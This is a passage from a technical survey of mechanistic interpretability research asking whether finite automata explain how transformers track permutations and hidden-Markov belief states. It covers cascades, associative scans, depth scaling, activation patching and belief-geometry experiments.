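A replacement test can distinguish this cascade from a network that carries the arrangement forward. Suppose an experimenter changes the direction stored after the third symbol from −1 to +1 and leaves the total unchanged. In a step-by-step automaton, the new direction would affect everything that follows, and the word would end in ABC. In the cascade, that copy of the direction sets the sign of only the third symbol's rotation, so the final total goes up by 2, the final direction stays at −1, and the word ends in CBA. Without the replacement,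 the word ends in BAC, so a single experiment has three distinguishable outcomes.

The cascade would pass the other tests easily. Its outputs are correct as long as the lookup tables cover the totals. Simple maps can recover the direction and the total, and its parts have only two and three states. The six-state automaton also passes the tests for outputs, state map and economy, but it fails the replacement test when the experimenter changes an intermediate direction.

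Trained networks give some indirect support for decomposition. On an automaton with the same six-element group, Liu and colleagues' best three-layer network got 47.4% of the states right, and their best five-layer network got 100%. When the ring had four places instead of three, two layers were enough to get 98.0%. The quaternion group has as many elements as the four-place ring automaton but doesn't split into two counters in the same direct way, and networks needed six layers to get above 99% on it.

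These figures fit the idea that automata with more complicated decompositions need deeper networks, but they don't show that the networks use those decompositions. Two layers are fewer than the construction's four, and the number of stages doesn't explain why the ring of three was harder to learn than the ring of four.

### The same automaton or a different one?

A cascade is itself an automaton whose states are the combined states of its parts. For three-object permutations, the cascade is the original automaton with its states relabeled. Its two directions and three totals make six pairs, one for each arrangement.

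The match is less exact if the outputs report only the place of A. Three states are then enough, but the symbols still generate all six permutations, and the cascade still tracks the direction. The single symbol "rotate" and the six-symbol word above both put A in place 1, so the three-state automaton treats them as equivalent. The cascade gives the same outputs but distinguishes the two strings, because "rotate" has an even number of swaps and the six-symbol word has an odd number. If a linear map can tell such strings apart inside a network, and changing the direction changes the output, then the network is using a distinction that the three-state automaton lacks.

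Evaluating the cascade in parallel makes the computation differ even further from the original automaton's. Even the cascade's small parts don't step through their states, since a counter becomes a total with a table and a memory cell becomes a lookup. The original automaton still specifies what the network should compute and explains why the parts fit together. But an account of how the network computes it has to include the totals and lookups, which makes it a shortcut account.

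Such an account also has to specify which decomposition the network uses. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to factorising a number into primes, except that the factorisation isn't unique. For groups, the simple factors are always the same, but a network may still combine them in different ways or not separate them at all. For instance, a counter modulo 6 could be a single total with a table of remainders, or a counter modulo 2 beside a counter modulo 3. If there are two counters, an experimenter should be able to change the parity without changing the remainder modulo 3, which would turn an answer of 1 into 4. If there is only one table of remainders, there should be no separate parity to change.

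For three-object permutations, the main alternative to the two-stage cascade is the associative scan. In Liu and colleagues' version of the scan, each position attends to itself and to the position 1 step back in the first layer, 2 steps back in the second and 4 in the third. The cascade needs attention spread over the whole string, and the direction should be readable in an earlier layer than the total. A string with an unusual number of swaps should cause errors in the cascade's parity table, but a scan would not make this kind of error because it never counts swaps.

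Liu and colleagues don't claim that their trained networks follow any of the constructions in their proofs, and they could interpret only a few simple models. For the grid, the attention patterns fit running totals better than a cascade of memory cells. For three-object permutations, we can't tell from accuracy and depth alone whether their networks use the two-stage cascade.

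## Five-object permutations in trained transformers

Permutations of five objects don't split into counters and memory cells, so the two-stage method for three objects has no counterpart for five. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every fixed-depth network must fail to track five objects on long enough strings. Trained transformers can still track them accurately on strings of 100 symbols, most likely by using the associative scan.

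### The scan on eight permutations

Liu and colleagues use the scan to prove their Theorem 1, which covers every finite automaton. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l symbols. Layer l computes this by composing the position's own result from layer l−1 with the layer l−1 result from 2^(l−1) positions earlier.

Here is a run with two symbols. "Rotate" moves the last object to the front and every other object one place to the right, and "swap" exchanges the objects in the first two places. Each entry shows what the segment would do to the arrangement ABCDE.

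| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | rotate | swap | rotate | rotate | swap | rotate | swap | rotate |
| Layer 1 | EABCD | AEBCD | EBACD | DEABC | AEBCD | EBACD | AEBCD | EBACD |
| Layer 2 | EABCD | AEBCD | DAEBC | CDAEB | EDBAC | CEDAB | ADEBC | DBEAC |
| Layer 3 | EABCD | AEBCD | DAEBC | CDAEB | DCAEB | BDCAE | DBCAE | EDBCA |

The bottom row gives the true arrangement after each symbol. Position 8 computes the last entry by applying its own DBEAC to the CDAEB from position 4. As an instruction, DBEAC means "move the fourth object to first place, leave the second where it is, and move the fifth to third place, the first to fourth and the third to fifth", which turns CDAEB into EDBCA.

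After two layers, only the first four positions hold true states. Position 8 holds EBACD after one layer and DBEAC after two, but the objects are never in either arrangement during this run.

Three layers cover eight symbols, and twelve could in principle cover 4,096. The width doesn't have to grow with the length of the string. For an automaton with n states, the map for a segment of the string is a list of n destinations, one for each starting state, and the feedforward network needs a width proportional to n².

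In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) doubt that standard transformers can carry out this exact construction, because its weights depend on the length of the string, it needs special position information, and it omits the connections that add each layer's output to the existing vector. Their own version keeps those connections and uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. It needs 33 layers for 100 symbols, and twelve layers are guaranteed to be enough for only two. They also prove that one block of eight layers, repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, works at every length with the same weights. The number of layers added per doubling of string length could therefore be between one and eight, depending on the construction, and only experiments can show what training produces.

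### Depth in trained networks

The 19 automata that Liu and colleagues used for training include four permutation groups of four or five objects. A4 and S4 are the four-object counterparts of A5 and S5. These are the best accuracies from 20 runs on strings of 100 symbols:

| Group | Solvable? | Different symbols | 3 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | yes | 2 | 49.1% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
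| S4 | yes | 8 | 22.0% | 50.8% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| A5 | no | 3 | 32.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S5 | no | 8 | 14.6% | 32.8% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

Each network was trained on at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it can't have memorised the answers. Training was unreliable, and with 13 layers the median run on S5 got 91.2% of the states right.

Solvability makes no visible difference at this length. S4 is solvable but needed as many layers as S5, and A5 needed fewer than its solvable subgroup A4. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may be easier to learn because a label for one of 60 states carries more information than a label for one of 12. The complexity limit concerns how depth must grow with length, so results at a single length can't test it.

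The figures don't fit a strict pairwise scan either. A three-layer scan would get the first eight states right and guess the rest, for about 10% accuracy on A5, but the best three-layer network reached 32.5%. Three symbols give only 81 possible blocks of four, so a layer could look up the effect of a whole block instead of composing two maps. On S5, by contrast, seven layers should be enough for 100 symbols, but the best seven-layer network was right only a third of the time.

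Merrill and Sabharwal measured the cost of a doubling directly. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences from A5, up to 1,024 symbols long, and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95%. The best networks at each depth d followed the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

where n is that position. It takes about five extra layers to double the length. On this line, 12 layers reach about 55 symbols and 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven symbols.

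These networks were trained on strings of 1,024 symbols but still failed far short of that length, so depth probably limited them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, found a similar limit in small transformers that multiplied 8 to 128 group elements. When the networks had to answer in a single pass, their accuracy collapsed beyond a length that increased with the number of layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that on a different task, following a chain of lookups through a string, each extra layer from two to six roughly doubled the longest chain the network could learn.

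A scan would produce logarithmic growth, but so would other methods that combine increasingly long segments. Distinguishing them requires looking at the activations.

### Four candidates and how to tell them apart

Li and colleagues trained models from Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small open language models, to give the arrangement of objects after every permutation in a sequence. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five. Some models started out pretrained and others started from random weights. Most of the detailed results come from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers.

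They considered four methods that a transformer might use:

- **Sequential:** compose one permutation per layer, from left to right.
- **Parallel:** compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects but, on the usual conjecture, not for five.
- **Associative:** run the scan.
- **Parity-associative:** compute the parity of the arrangement in a few early layers, then find the rest of the answer with a scan.

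The sequential method was an unlikely candidate for these strings, since a 12-layer network has room for about 12 chained transitions.

In one test, a form of activation patching, Li and colleagues took a string and made a copy with a different first permutation. Every permutation is invertible, so this changes every later arrangement. They then ran the network on the altered copy but, at one layer, restored the original activations for the first t positions. If the final answer moved back towards the original, information about the first permutation was still somewhere in those positions, in a form that later layers used.

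In the run of eight symbols above, the effect of the first "rotate" after one layer will reach position 8 through position 2, so restoring position 1 alone does not change the final answer, but restoring positions 1 and 2 does. The restored part has to extend to position 4 after two layers and to position 8 after three.

The other test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations. One probe tried to read the final arrangement from the last position at each layer, and another tried to read only its parity. The four methods predict different results. Here T is the number of symbols and l the layer:

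| Method | Part of the string to restore | Share of arrangements the probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one position longer per layer | l/T |
| Parallel | first position, then suddenly the whole string | all of them, from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | twice as long with each layer | 2^l/T |
| Parity-associative | whole string from an early layer for parity, twice as long with each layer for the rest | parity from an early layer, arrangements as 2^l/T |

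### The two mechanisms they found

Every network that learned the task well matched one of the last two rows. Some gave associative results on both tests, and others parity-associative results on both. Li and colleagues found no evidence of sequential or fully parallel computation with either three or five objects.

The parity-associative networks begin much like the parity networks that count. Some of their early attention heads attend mostly to the odd permutations, which is necessary for counting them. Among networks for three objects, a head in one parity-associative network did this at about 90% of the lengths tested, while no head in an associative network did so at more than 4%. The parity-associative networks also learned the parity over all 100 symbols before they learned the arrangements, whereas the associative networks learned both together.

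Less is known about what the parity-associative networks compute after the parity. For three objects, the six arrangements form a triangular prism in the activations, with the even arrangements on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. Which even arrangement shares an edge with which odd one varies from network to network. For five objects, Li and colleagues found four clusters that depend on the position of one particular object, but these don't determine the full arrangement.

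Surprisingly, no network fully learned the cascade of two counters, which can track three objects in a fixed number of layers at any sequence length. The parity-associative networks learned its first stage, the direction, but then used something like a scan where a running total modulo 3 would have been enough. Such a method runs out of layers on long sequences, so an explanation of these networks needs a length bound even though the automaton is solvable.

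Small changes could also determine which mechanism a network learned, and sometimes two runs differed only in the order of the training data. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were trained from scratch, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly in both cases. First training a model to predict parity made it learn the parity-associative mechanism. The same automaton describes the correct answers of all these networks, so it can't show which mechanism a given network has.

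Li and colleagues caution that the test results they looked for are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence of each method. A network that combined segments in threes, or used segments that overlapped irregularly, would also need exponentially longer restored prefixes. The attention patterns in the associative networks do form trees, but with redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues probed for the final arrangement and its parity, which doesn't test whether the middle layers hold the products of shorter segments. In the run above, such a test would check for DBEAC at position 8 after two layers.

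In the patching experiments, restoring a short prefix had no effect in the deeper layers. If those layers still read the first symbol from its original position, restoring that position should have had an effect. By then, the network was relying on something it had computed from the symbol and stored at later positions.

### Why the accuracy drops near 100 symbols

The networks were almost perfect up to about the length of their training strings, and then their accuracy fell sharply. An ideal 12-layer scan would work for strings of up to 4,096 symbols. In the associative networks, accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement fell at the same length, but in the parity-associative networks, accuracy on parity held up to longer lengths.

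Depth could be part of the reason, since the networks of Merrill and Sabharwal used nearly five layers per doubling. But another experiment suggests that training length matters too. Li and colleagues trained some networks for three objects on the first 10 symbols of each string, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. After the second stage, all of them were perfect at 25 symbols. The associative ones could already handle 50, but the parity-associative ones could not. Networks of the parity-associative kind can learn to handle about 100 symbols, so these can't have failed at 50 for lack of layers.

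One explanation is that the scan needs a head that attends 128 positions back to handle strings longer than 128 symbols. A network trained on strings of 100 symbols never has to attend that far back, so nothing in training would produce such a head.

The bound in an explanation of these networks should therefore come from measurements. The number of layers gives at best a loose upper limit.

### Why StateBench transformers failed

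Transformers did much worse in the StateBench experiments. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, they failed to fully learn the general finite tasks even at the lengths they were trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, learned the same data perfectly at those lengths. It stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length when negative eigenvalues were allowed.

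The task looks similar, because the hard part is following swaps, but it is different in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | StateBench |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 or 5 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, plus a temporary one |
| One swap | part of a single symbol | three assignments through the temporary variable |
| Other updates | none | new values that overwrite old ones |
| Training signal | arrangement after every symbol | text of the assignments, then the final values |

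A StateBench network first has to learn that lines such as "TMP <- a", "a <- c" and "c <- TMP" together swap the values of a and c. It also has to handle up to 16 variables, which have about 21 trillion possible orders, compared with 120 for five objects.

The training signal may matter most. When a network has to give the arrangement after every symbol, each string provides easy targets after the first few symbols as well as hard ones near the end. Li and colleagues saw their networks learn short prefixes first and then longer ones. StateBench strings have targets only at the end.

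Liu and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM on S5 with a random share of the state labels hidden. Transformers could fail to find a good solution when few labels were left, while the LSTM did well at every setting. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) similarly reports that transformers needed frequent information about the variables' values to track permutations written as short Python sessions.

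However, labels don't need to give the whole state. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the labels gave only the position of one of five objects, as in the automaton that follows one ball among five cups. The best transformer was 99.6% accurate.

Nobody has varied the differences between the two set-ups one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The two results are still compatible, because transformers can learn a scan-like method for five objects when the training is favourable and may not learn one when it isn't. We shouldn't extend an account based on networks like those of Li and colleagues to every transformer given a state-tracking task.

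### Pretrained models and boxes

That warning applies especially to ordinary language models. StateBench also tests open pretrained models that were not trained on the task, including two with 7 billion parameters. On general finite data, all of these models performed at chance at every length. Frontier models, which can write out intermediate steps, fell to chance on such data only when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

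In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an easier task in plain English. The text describes seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a question about what one box contains. The researchers used models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and didn't train them further.

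Linear probes trained on CodeLlama-13B at the last word before the answer could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% on the objects that the text mentioned, where chance was about 12%. The model evidently didn't keep a record of all the boxes as it read. It also didn't work through the changes to one box layer by layer, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to decode from earlier layers. It seems to have gathered the relevant facts all at once when the question came.

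The researchers also found that the model marks an object as removed regardless of which box the instruction names. This predicts errors when the instruction names the wrong box. If the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove it from Box 0 should leave it in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the hat in about 60% of these failures or slightly more.

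Tang and colleagues contrast this with the scan-like networks and suspect that the difference comes from the wording of their instructions, which name each object. When an instruction names both the object and its new box, the last instruction about an object is usually enough to locate it, so the task is closer to a set of memory cells than to five-object permutations. An automaton whose states list the contents of every box would still describe CodeLlama-13B poorly, because it would fail the output test on the hat example and probing found no linear state map for it.

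### The five tests

Li and colleagues' associative networks have two candidate explanations. One is the automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the five objects, which takes one step per symbol. The other is the scan, whose variables are the maps for whole segments of the input.

Both give the right outputs up to about 100 symbols. A linear state map can also read the arrangement near the top of the network. In lower layers it works only at early positions, and the number of positions it covers grows roughly exponentially with depth. The scan explains this pattern, but the 120-state automaton doesn't predict it because it has no layers.

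Both accounts are compact. Each map here corresponds to one arrangement, so the scan needs only 120 maps, and one table of their 14,400 pairwise products covers every composition. By contrast, a table of answers for all strings of 100 permutations would need about 10^208 entries.

The transition and replacement tests can distinguish a scan from a step-by-step automaton. An error that arises at position 7 after the first layer would affect position 8 in a step-by-step automaton, but not in a scan, where position 8 reads from position 7 only in the first layer.

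For a replacement test, suppose an experimenter takes the run of eight symbols and replaces CDAEB at position 4, after the second layer, with ABCDE:

| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | CDAEB | DCAEB | BDCAE | DBCAE | EDBCA |
| Prediction of the step-by-step automaton | ABCDE | BACDE | EBACD | BEACD | DBEAC |
| Prediction of the scan | ABCDE | DCAEB | BDCAE | DBCAE | DBEAC |

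The answer at position 8 changes exactly as the automaton's transition function predicts. The answers at positions 5 to 7 don't change, because the third layer uses position 4 only for the answer at position 8. An experimenter who checked only the last answer would wrongly conclude that the network steps through the states.

Li and colleagues ran coarser patching experiments than this, replacing everything in a prefix at once and looking at the final answer. Their results are evidence against the step-by-step account and are consistent with the scan, but a stronger test would replace one segment's product and check all the later answers.

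### Is this a finite-state account?

The scan is arguably still a finite-state account with a length bound. Its variables take values in a finite set, the transition monoid, which doesn't grow with the string. The rule for combining them is the same at every layer and comes entirely from the automaton. A set of strings is recognisable by a finite automaton exactly when it is recognisable by a finite monoid, so on this view the monoid is another way of writing the automaton.

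The computation also uses true states. In an ideal scan, the network finds the arrangement after 1 symbol, then after 2, 4, 36 and 100, computing each from the one before. Each of these four jumps along the automaton's run is a correct transition if we treat a whole segment as a single symbol.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences of 12 elements of A5 and tested on sequences of 36. A separate model, trained to step from one of the transformer's top-layer hidden vectors to the next, still worked beyond the training length. The hidden vectors evidently contained enough information to continue the computation one symbol at a time.

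But in that case the separate model supplies the loop, and the transformer's own forward pass has none. This leads to the main objection, which is that a network running the scan can't discard the string and keep only its current state, as an automaton can. It computes the arrangement after symbol 101 by combining what positions 37 and 101 held one layer earlier, and those values depend on other positions in lower layers. It doesn't use the finished arrangement at position 100, so erasing that state would not affect the next answer, and the network could not continue if everything except that state were erased.

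The network therefore has to store more values as the string gets longer, although each value comes from a finite set. The scan also explains why there is a length limit, which the automaton can't do. An automaton with 120 states gives no reason to expect failure after 128 symbols, or after 100.

The objection seems stronger if the account is meant to describe how the network computes its answers. "The five-object automaton, up to about 100 symbols" is a correct length-bounded account of what the associative networks compute on strings like those in training. But they compute it by a shortcut, and an account of that process has to include the layers, the segments and the point at which the doubling stops.

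## Hidden Markov processes: an automaton that fits approximately

In every example so far, the string determines the automaton's state. In a hidden Markov process, the state changes randomly and an observer sees only symbols that give partial information about it, so the observer can only assign each state a probability. These probabilities usually take infinitely many values. In that case, a finite automaton can only approximate them, and the same is true of an automaton explanation of a network trained on such a process.

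### One belief update

A hidden Markov process has a finite set of hidden states. At each step the current state emits a symbol at random, and then the process moves at random to its next state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X) uses a process with four states and six symbols. From state 1, for example, the process stays in state 1 with probability 0.7, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2, and to state 3 with probability 0.1.

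The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows all the rules of the process, gives the hidden states after reading the symbols so far. Suppose the observer starts with 0.25 for each state and then sees symbol 1. The observer multiplies each probability by that state's chance of emitting symbol 1, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then allows for the hidden move:

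| State | Before | Chance of emitting symbol 1 | After seeing symbol 1 | After the hidden move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.830 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.033 |

The 0.611 is 0.7 × 0.830 + 0.1 × 0.032 + 0.25 × 0.106, because state 1 can follow states 1, 2 and 4 but not state 3. If the next symbol is 3, which state 2 emits 78% of the time, the same calculation gives state 2 a probability of 0.871. That probability would have been 0.848 if symbol 3 had come first, so the earlier symbol still has a small effect.

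The whole update fits in one formula:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the current belief written as a row, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probabilities of emitting the symbol x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator only rescales the new belief to sum to 1. The next belief depends only on the current belief and the symbol. Belief updating is therefore an automaton, but it may need infinitely many states.

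### Two hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

*Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) gives an example with two hidden states. State 1 always emits a triangle, then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. State 2 emits a triangle and stays, or emits a square and returns to state 1, also with equal probability.

A square tells the observer that the process is now in state 1. Every triangle after that makes state 1 less likely:

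| Triangles since the last square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Chance that the next symbol is a square | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |

The sequence never repeats, and each belief gives a different prediction, so no finite automaton predicts this process perfectly. But an automaton with 11 states comes close by counting triangles up to nine and treating all longer runs alike. In those longer runs, which are only about 1% of all runs, the true chance of a square lies between 0.455 and 0.5, so a fixed prediction of 0.477 is never off by more than 0.023.

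An observer who knows the process is in state 1 can lose track of the state after a triangle, because the process may then stay in state 1 or move to state 2. If the current hidden state and the symbol always determined the next hidden state, an observer who once knew the state would know it from then on, and a finite automaton would be enough. Jurgens and Crutchfield explain that when the next state isn't determined in this way, the set of beliefs is generally infinite.

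The set of beliefs can also have an intricate shape. The standard example is *Mess3*, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is three probabilities that sum to one, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), the beliefs form a Sierpinski gasket, a fractal of triangles within triangles.

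Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, worked out how large a finite approximation has to be. They divide the space of beliefs into small boxes and treat each occupied box as one state. This loses some information about the future, and as that loss d shrinks, the number of states grows no faster than about (1/d)^D, where D is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. In two of their examples D is about 1.8 and 1.9, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes at most roughly 60 to 80 times as many states. An automaton whose states record the last few symbols can need far more states if the influence of past symbols fades slowly.

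### Beliefs in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs inside a transformer. They trained a four-layer network to predict the next symbol of Mess3 from up to ten symbols of context. They then used linear regression to predict the exact beliefs from the 64 final activations. Plotted in the triangle, the regression's predictions reproduced the fractal.

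A flexible enough map might produce a fractal from anything, so Shai and colleagues checked for this. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has five hidden states and only 36 beliefs, so a 36-state automaton would be exact. A linear map could recover the beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues point out that several of these beliefs give the same next-symbol prediction, so the network can drop the difference between them before the output. The automaton's state may therefore be spread over several layers.

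Shai and colleagues say that they had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs to do Bayesian updating. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, later tested part of this on the same Mess3 network. They moved the activations so that the map would read a different belief, and checked whether the output changed to the matching prediction. When they fitted the map by ordinary regression, the output barely changed, even though that map reads the beliefs almost perfectly. It put over 90% of its weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

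A regression with a penalty on large weights read the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but steering with it worked, and the error in the output was about 110 times smaller. So the network's predictions depend on something close to the belief, though the most accurate map doesn't identify it. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on steering, which makes the success a little less impressive. They also intervened only at the end of the network, where the change can't affect later positions, so the experiment tests how the network gets from belief to prediction but not how it updates the belief.

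Longer training doesn't seem to make the match exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 similar networks for ten times as many steps, and the error in the beliefs kept falling. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error eventually rose a little and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network may be settling on an approximation to the ideal beliefs, one that a finite transformer can represent.

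### How attention produces the beliefs

A one-layer transformer can't update a belief ten times in a row. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that such networks instead add up a separate correction for each symbol. They start from the probabilities before any symbol arrives, which in Mess3 are one third for each hidden state. Each symbol then adds the change it would make if it were the only symbol observed.

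A symbol's contribution shrinks with age. If the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability x, every further step multiplies the contribution by 1 − 3x. With x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55. Suppose each state emits its favourite symbol 60% of the time, and the network reads a run of As. One A raises the probability of its state from 0.333 to 0.6, a change of 0.267, so two As give 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267:

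| Symbols read | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| AAA | 0.827 | 0.788 |

The sum is too high because the second A is less surprising after the first. A single attention head can compute such a sum, since the weights depend only on how far back a symbol is. In the trained networks, the attention weights fell off at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols were present. The activations after attention formed the fractal that the sum predicts, which differs from the true one. The feedforward network then adjusted the activations at each position so that they roughly formed the true fractal.

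The formula also predicts that a single attention head will fail when x is more than one third, because the factor is then negative and the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did worse on these processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is good evidence for the account, because a general ability to fit the data would give no reason to expect trouble specifically above one third.

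This is a shortcut account because no position uses the belief computed at the previous position. It fits best when each state emits its most likely symbol between 20% and 60% of the time. Shai and colleagues used a process where that figure was 85% and a network with four layers, so we can't assume that their network worked the same way.

### Four clusters for four hidden states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests whether a small number of discrete states could replace a continuous belief. It trained 15 two-layer transformers on sequences of 40 symbols, with five networks at each of three levels of observability. The hidden states moved by the same rules at every level, but the symbols revealed less about them at the harder levels. State 1 emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time at the easy level, 45% at the medium and 24% at the hard. All the networks predicted nearly as well as the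 ideal observer, within about 0.02 nats per symbol (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

X then sorted the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. On fresh sequences, X counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the four states, which is zero for a perfect match:

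| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

At the easy level, good recovery is not evidence that training produced the structure. The trained networks do much better than shuffled or random states, but an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights had an error of 0.120, against 0.114 for the trained networks, and that difference could easily be chance. This is probably because even random weights pass on the latest symbol, which nearly determines the state at the easy level. Training clearly helps only at the medium level, where the trained network had a lower error than the untrained one for all five seeds.

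Recent symbols may be enough to explain the result, even though the control that clusters the last four symbols directly did worse than random states. When X used a linear map to read the exact belief, the last four symbols did better than the trained activations at all three levels. The recent symbols therefore contain the information, but they don't fall into four useful clusters.

At the hard level, even the ideal observer could barely infer the hidden state. Its best guess was right 38.0% of the time, compared with about 37% for always guessing the most common state. The networks still predicted well, so the failure lies in the four-state description rather than in the networks.

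X also intervened on the activations. In the swap experiment, X replaced a network's activations at one position with those from another sequence, taken either from the same cluster or from a different one. In the forcing experiment, X inserted the centre of a cluster and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state:

| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
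|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output, swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output, swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from target, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance from target, right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance from target, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

At the easy and medium levels, the clusters matter for the output. Activations from the same cluster are nearly interchangeable, and the right centre moves the output towards its target while the wrong one doesn't. At the easy level, the output remains considerably far from the target even with the right centre, probably because the centre represents an uncertain belief and the target assumes certainty. At the hard level, the right and wrong centres work equally well, so the improvement doesn't depend on which state a centre represents.

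X repeated the transition measurements with a second set of hidden transition probabilities. The error again rose from the easy level to the hard level, where it was higher than for random states.

### How errors grow

An automaton that is very accurate at each step can still become useless over a long string. Suppose its transitions agree with a network's 999 times in 1,000. If an experimenter reads the state from the network's activations before every step, the automaton's next state is right 99.9% of the time at any length where that agreement holds. If the automaton runs on its own from the starting state, its accuracy depends on whether later inputs return it to the correct state after an error.

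*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) notes that no input to a permutation automaton ever merges two states, so an automaton in the wrong state stays wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. If each step is correct with probability 0.999 and no errors cancel, the chance of being in the right state after n steps is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000.

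Later errors that happen to restore the correct state make little difference when there are many states. With 60 states and errors that are equally likely to land on any wrong state, they raise the chance of being in the correct state after 1,000 steps from 36.8% to 37.2%. Parity has only two states, so a second error always cancels the first and the chance is 57%, though guessing would already give 50%.

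In a memory cell, by contrast, each write erases any earlier error. If one symbol in ten is a write and one transition in 1,000 goes wrong, the cell holds the correct value about 99% of the time, whether it has run for a thousand steps or a million.

Beliefs usually behave more like the memory cell. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that for a broad class of processes, reading the same symbols brings any two beliefs closer together. In their two-state example, reading a single square makes them identical. If each step multiplies old errors by 0.55, as in the worked example for Mess3, and adds a new error of at most e, the total never exceeds e/0.45, or about 2.2e. A coarse automaton for such a process can therefore stay accurate on sequences of any length, although a network trained on short sequences may not.

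### What an approximate account should state

The medium-level result from *Markovian Circuit Tracing* is that, on 40-symbol sequences from this process, four clusters of activations follow one another with probabilities that differ from the true ones by 0.221 on average, compared with 0.271 for an untrained network and 0.355 for shuffled clusters. This supports a narrower claim than "the network implements a four-state machine", which omits the input distribution, sequence length, error measure and controls that a reader would need to check it.

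The trained network's score of 0.221 is hard to interpret without the controls. Random states score 0.359, so the useful range is narrow, and the untrained network already covers more than half of the distance from random states to the trained result. Without the untrained network as a control, one would credit the whole difference between random states and the trained network to learning.

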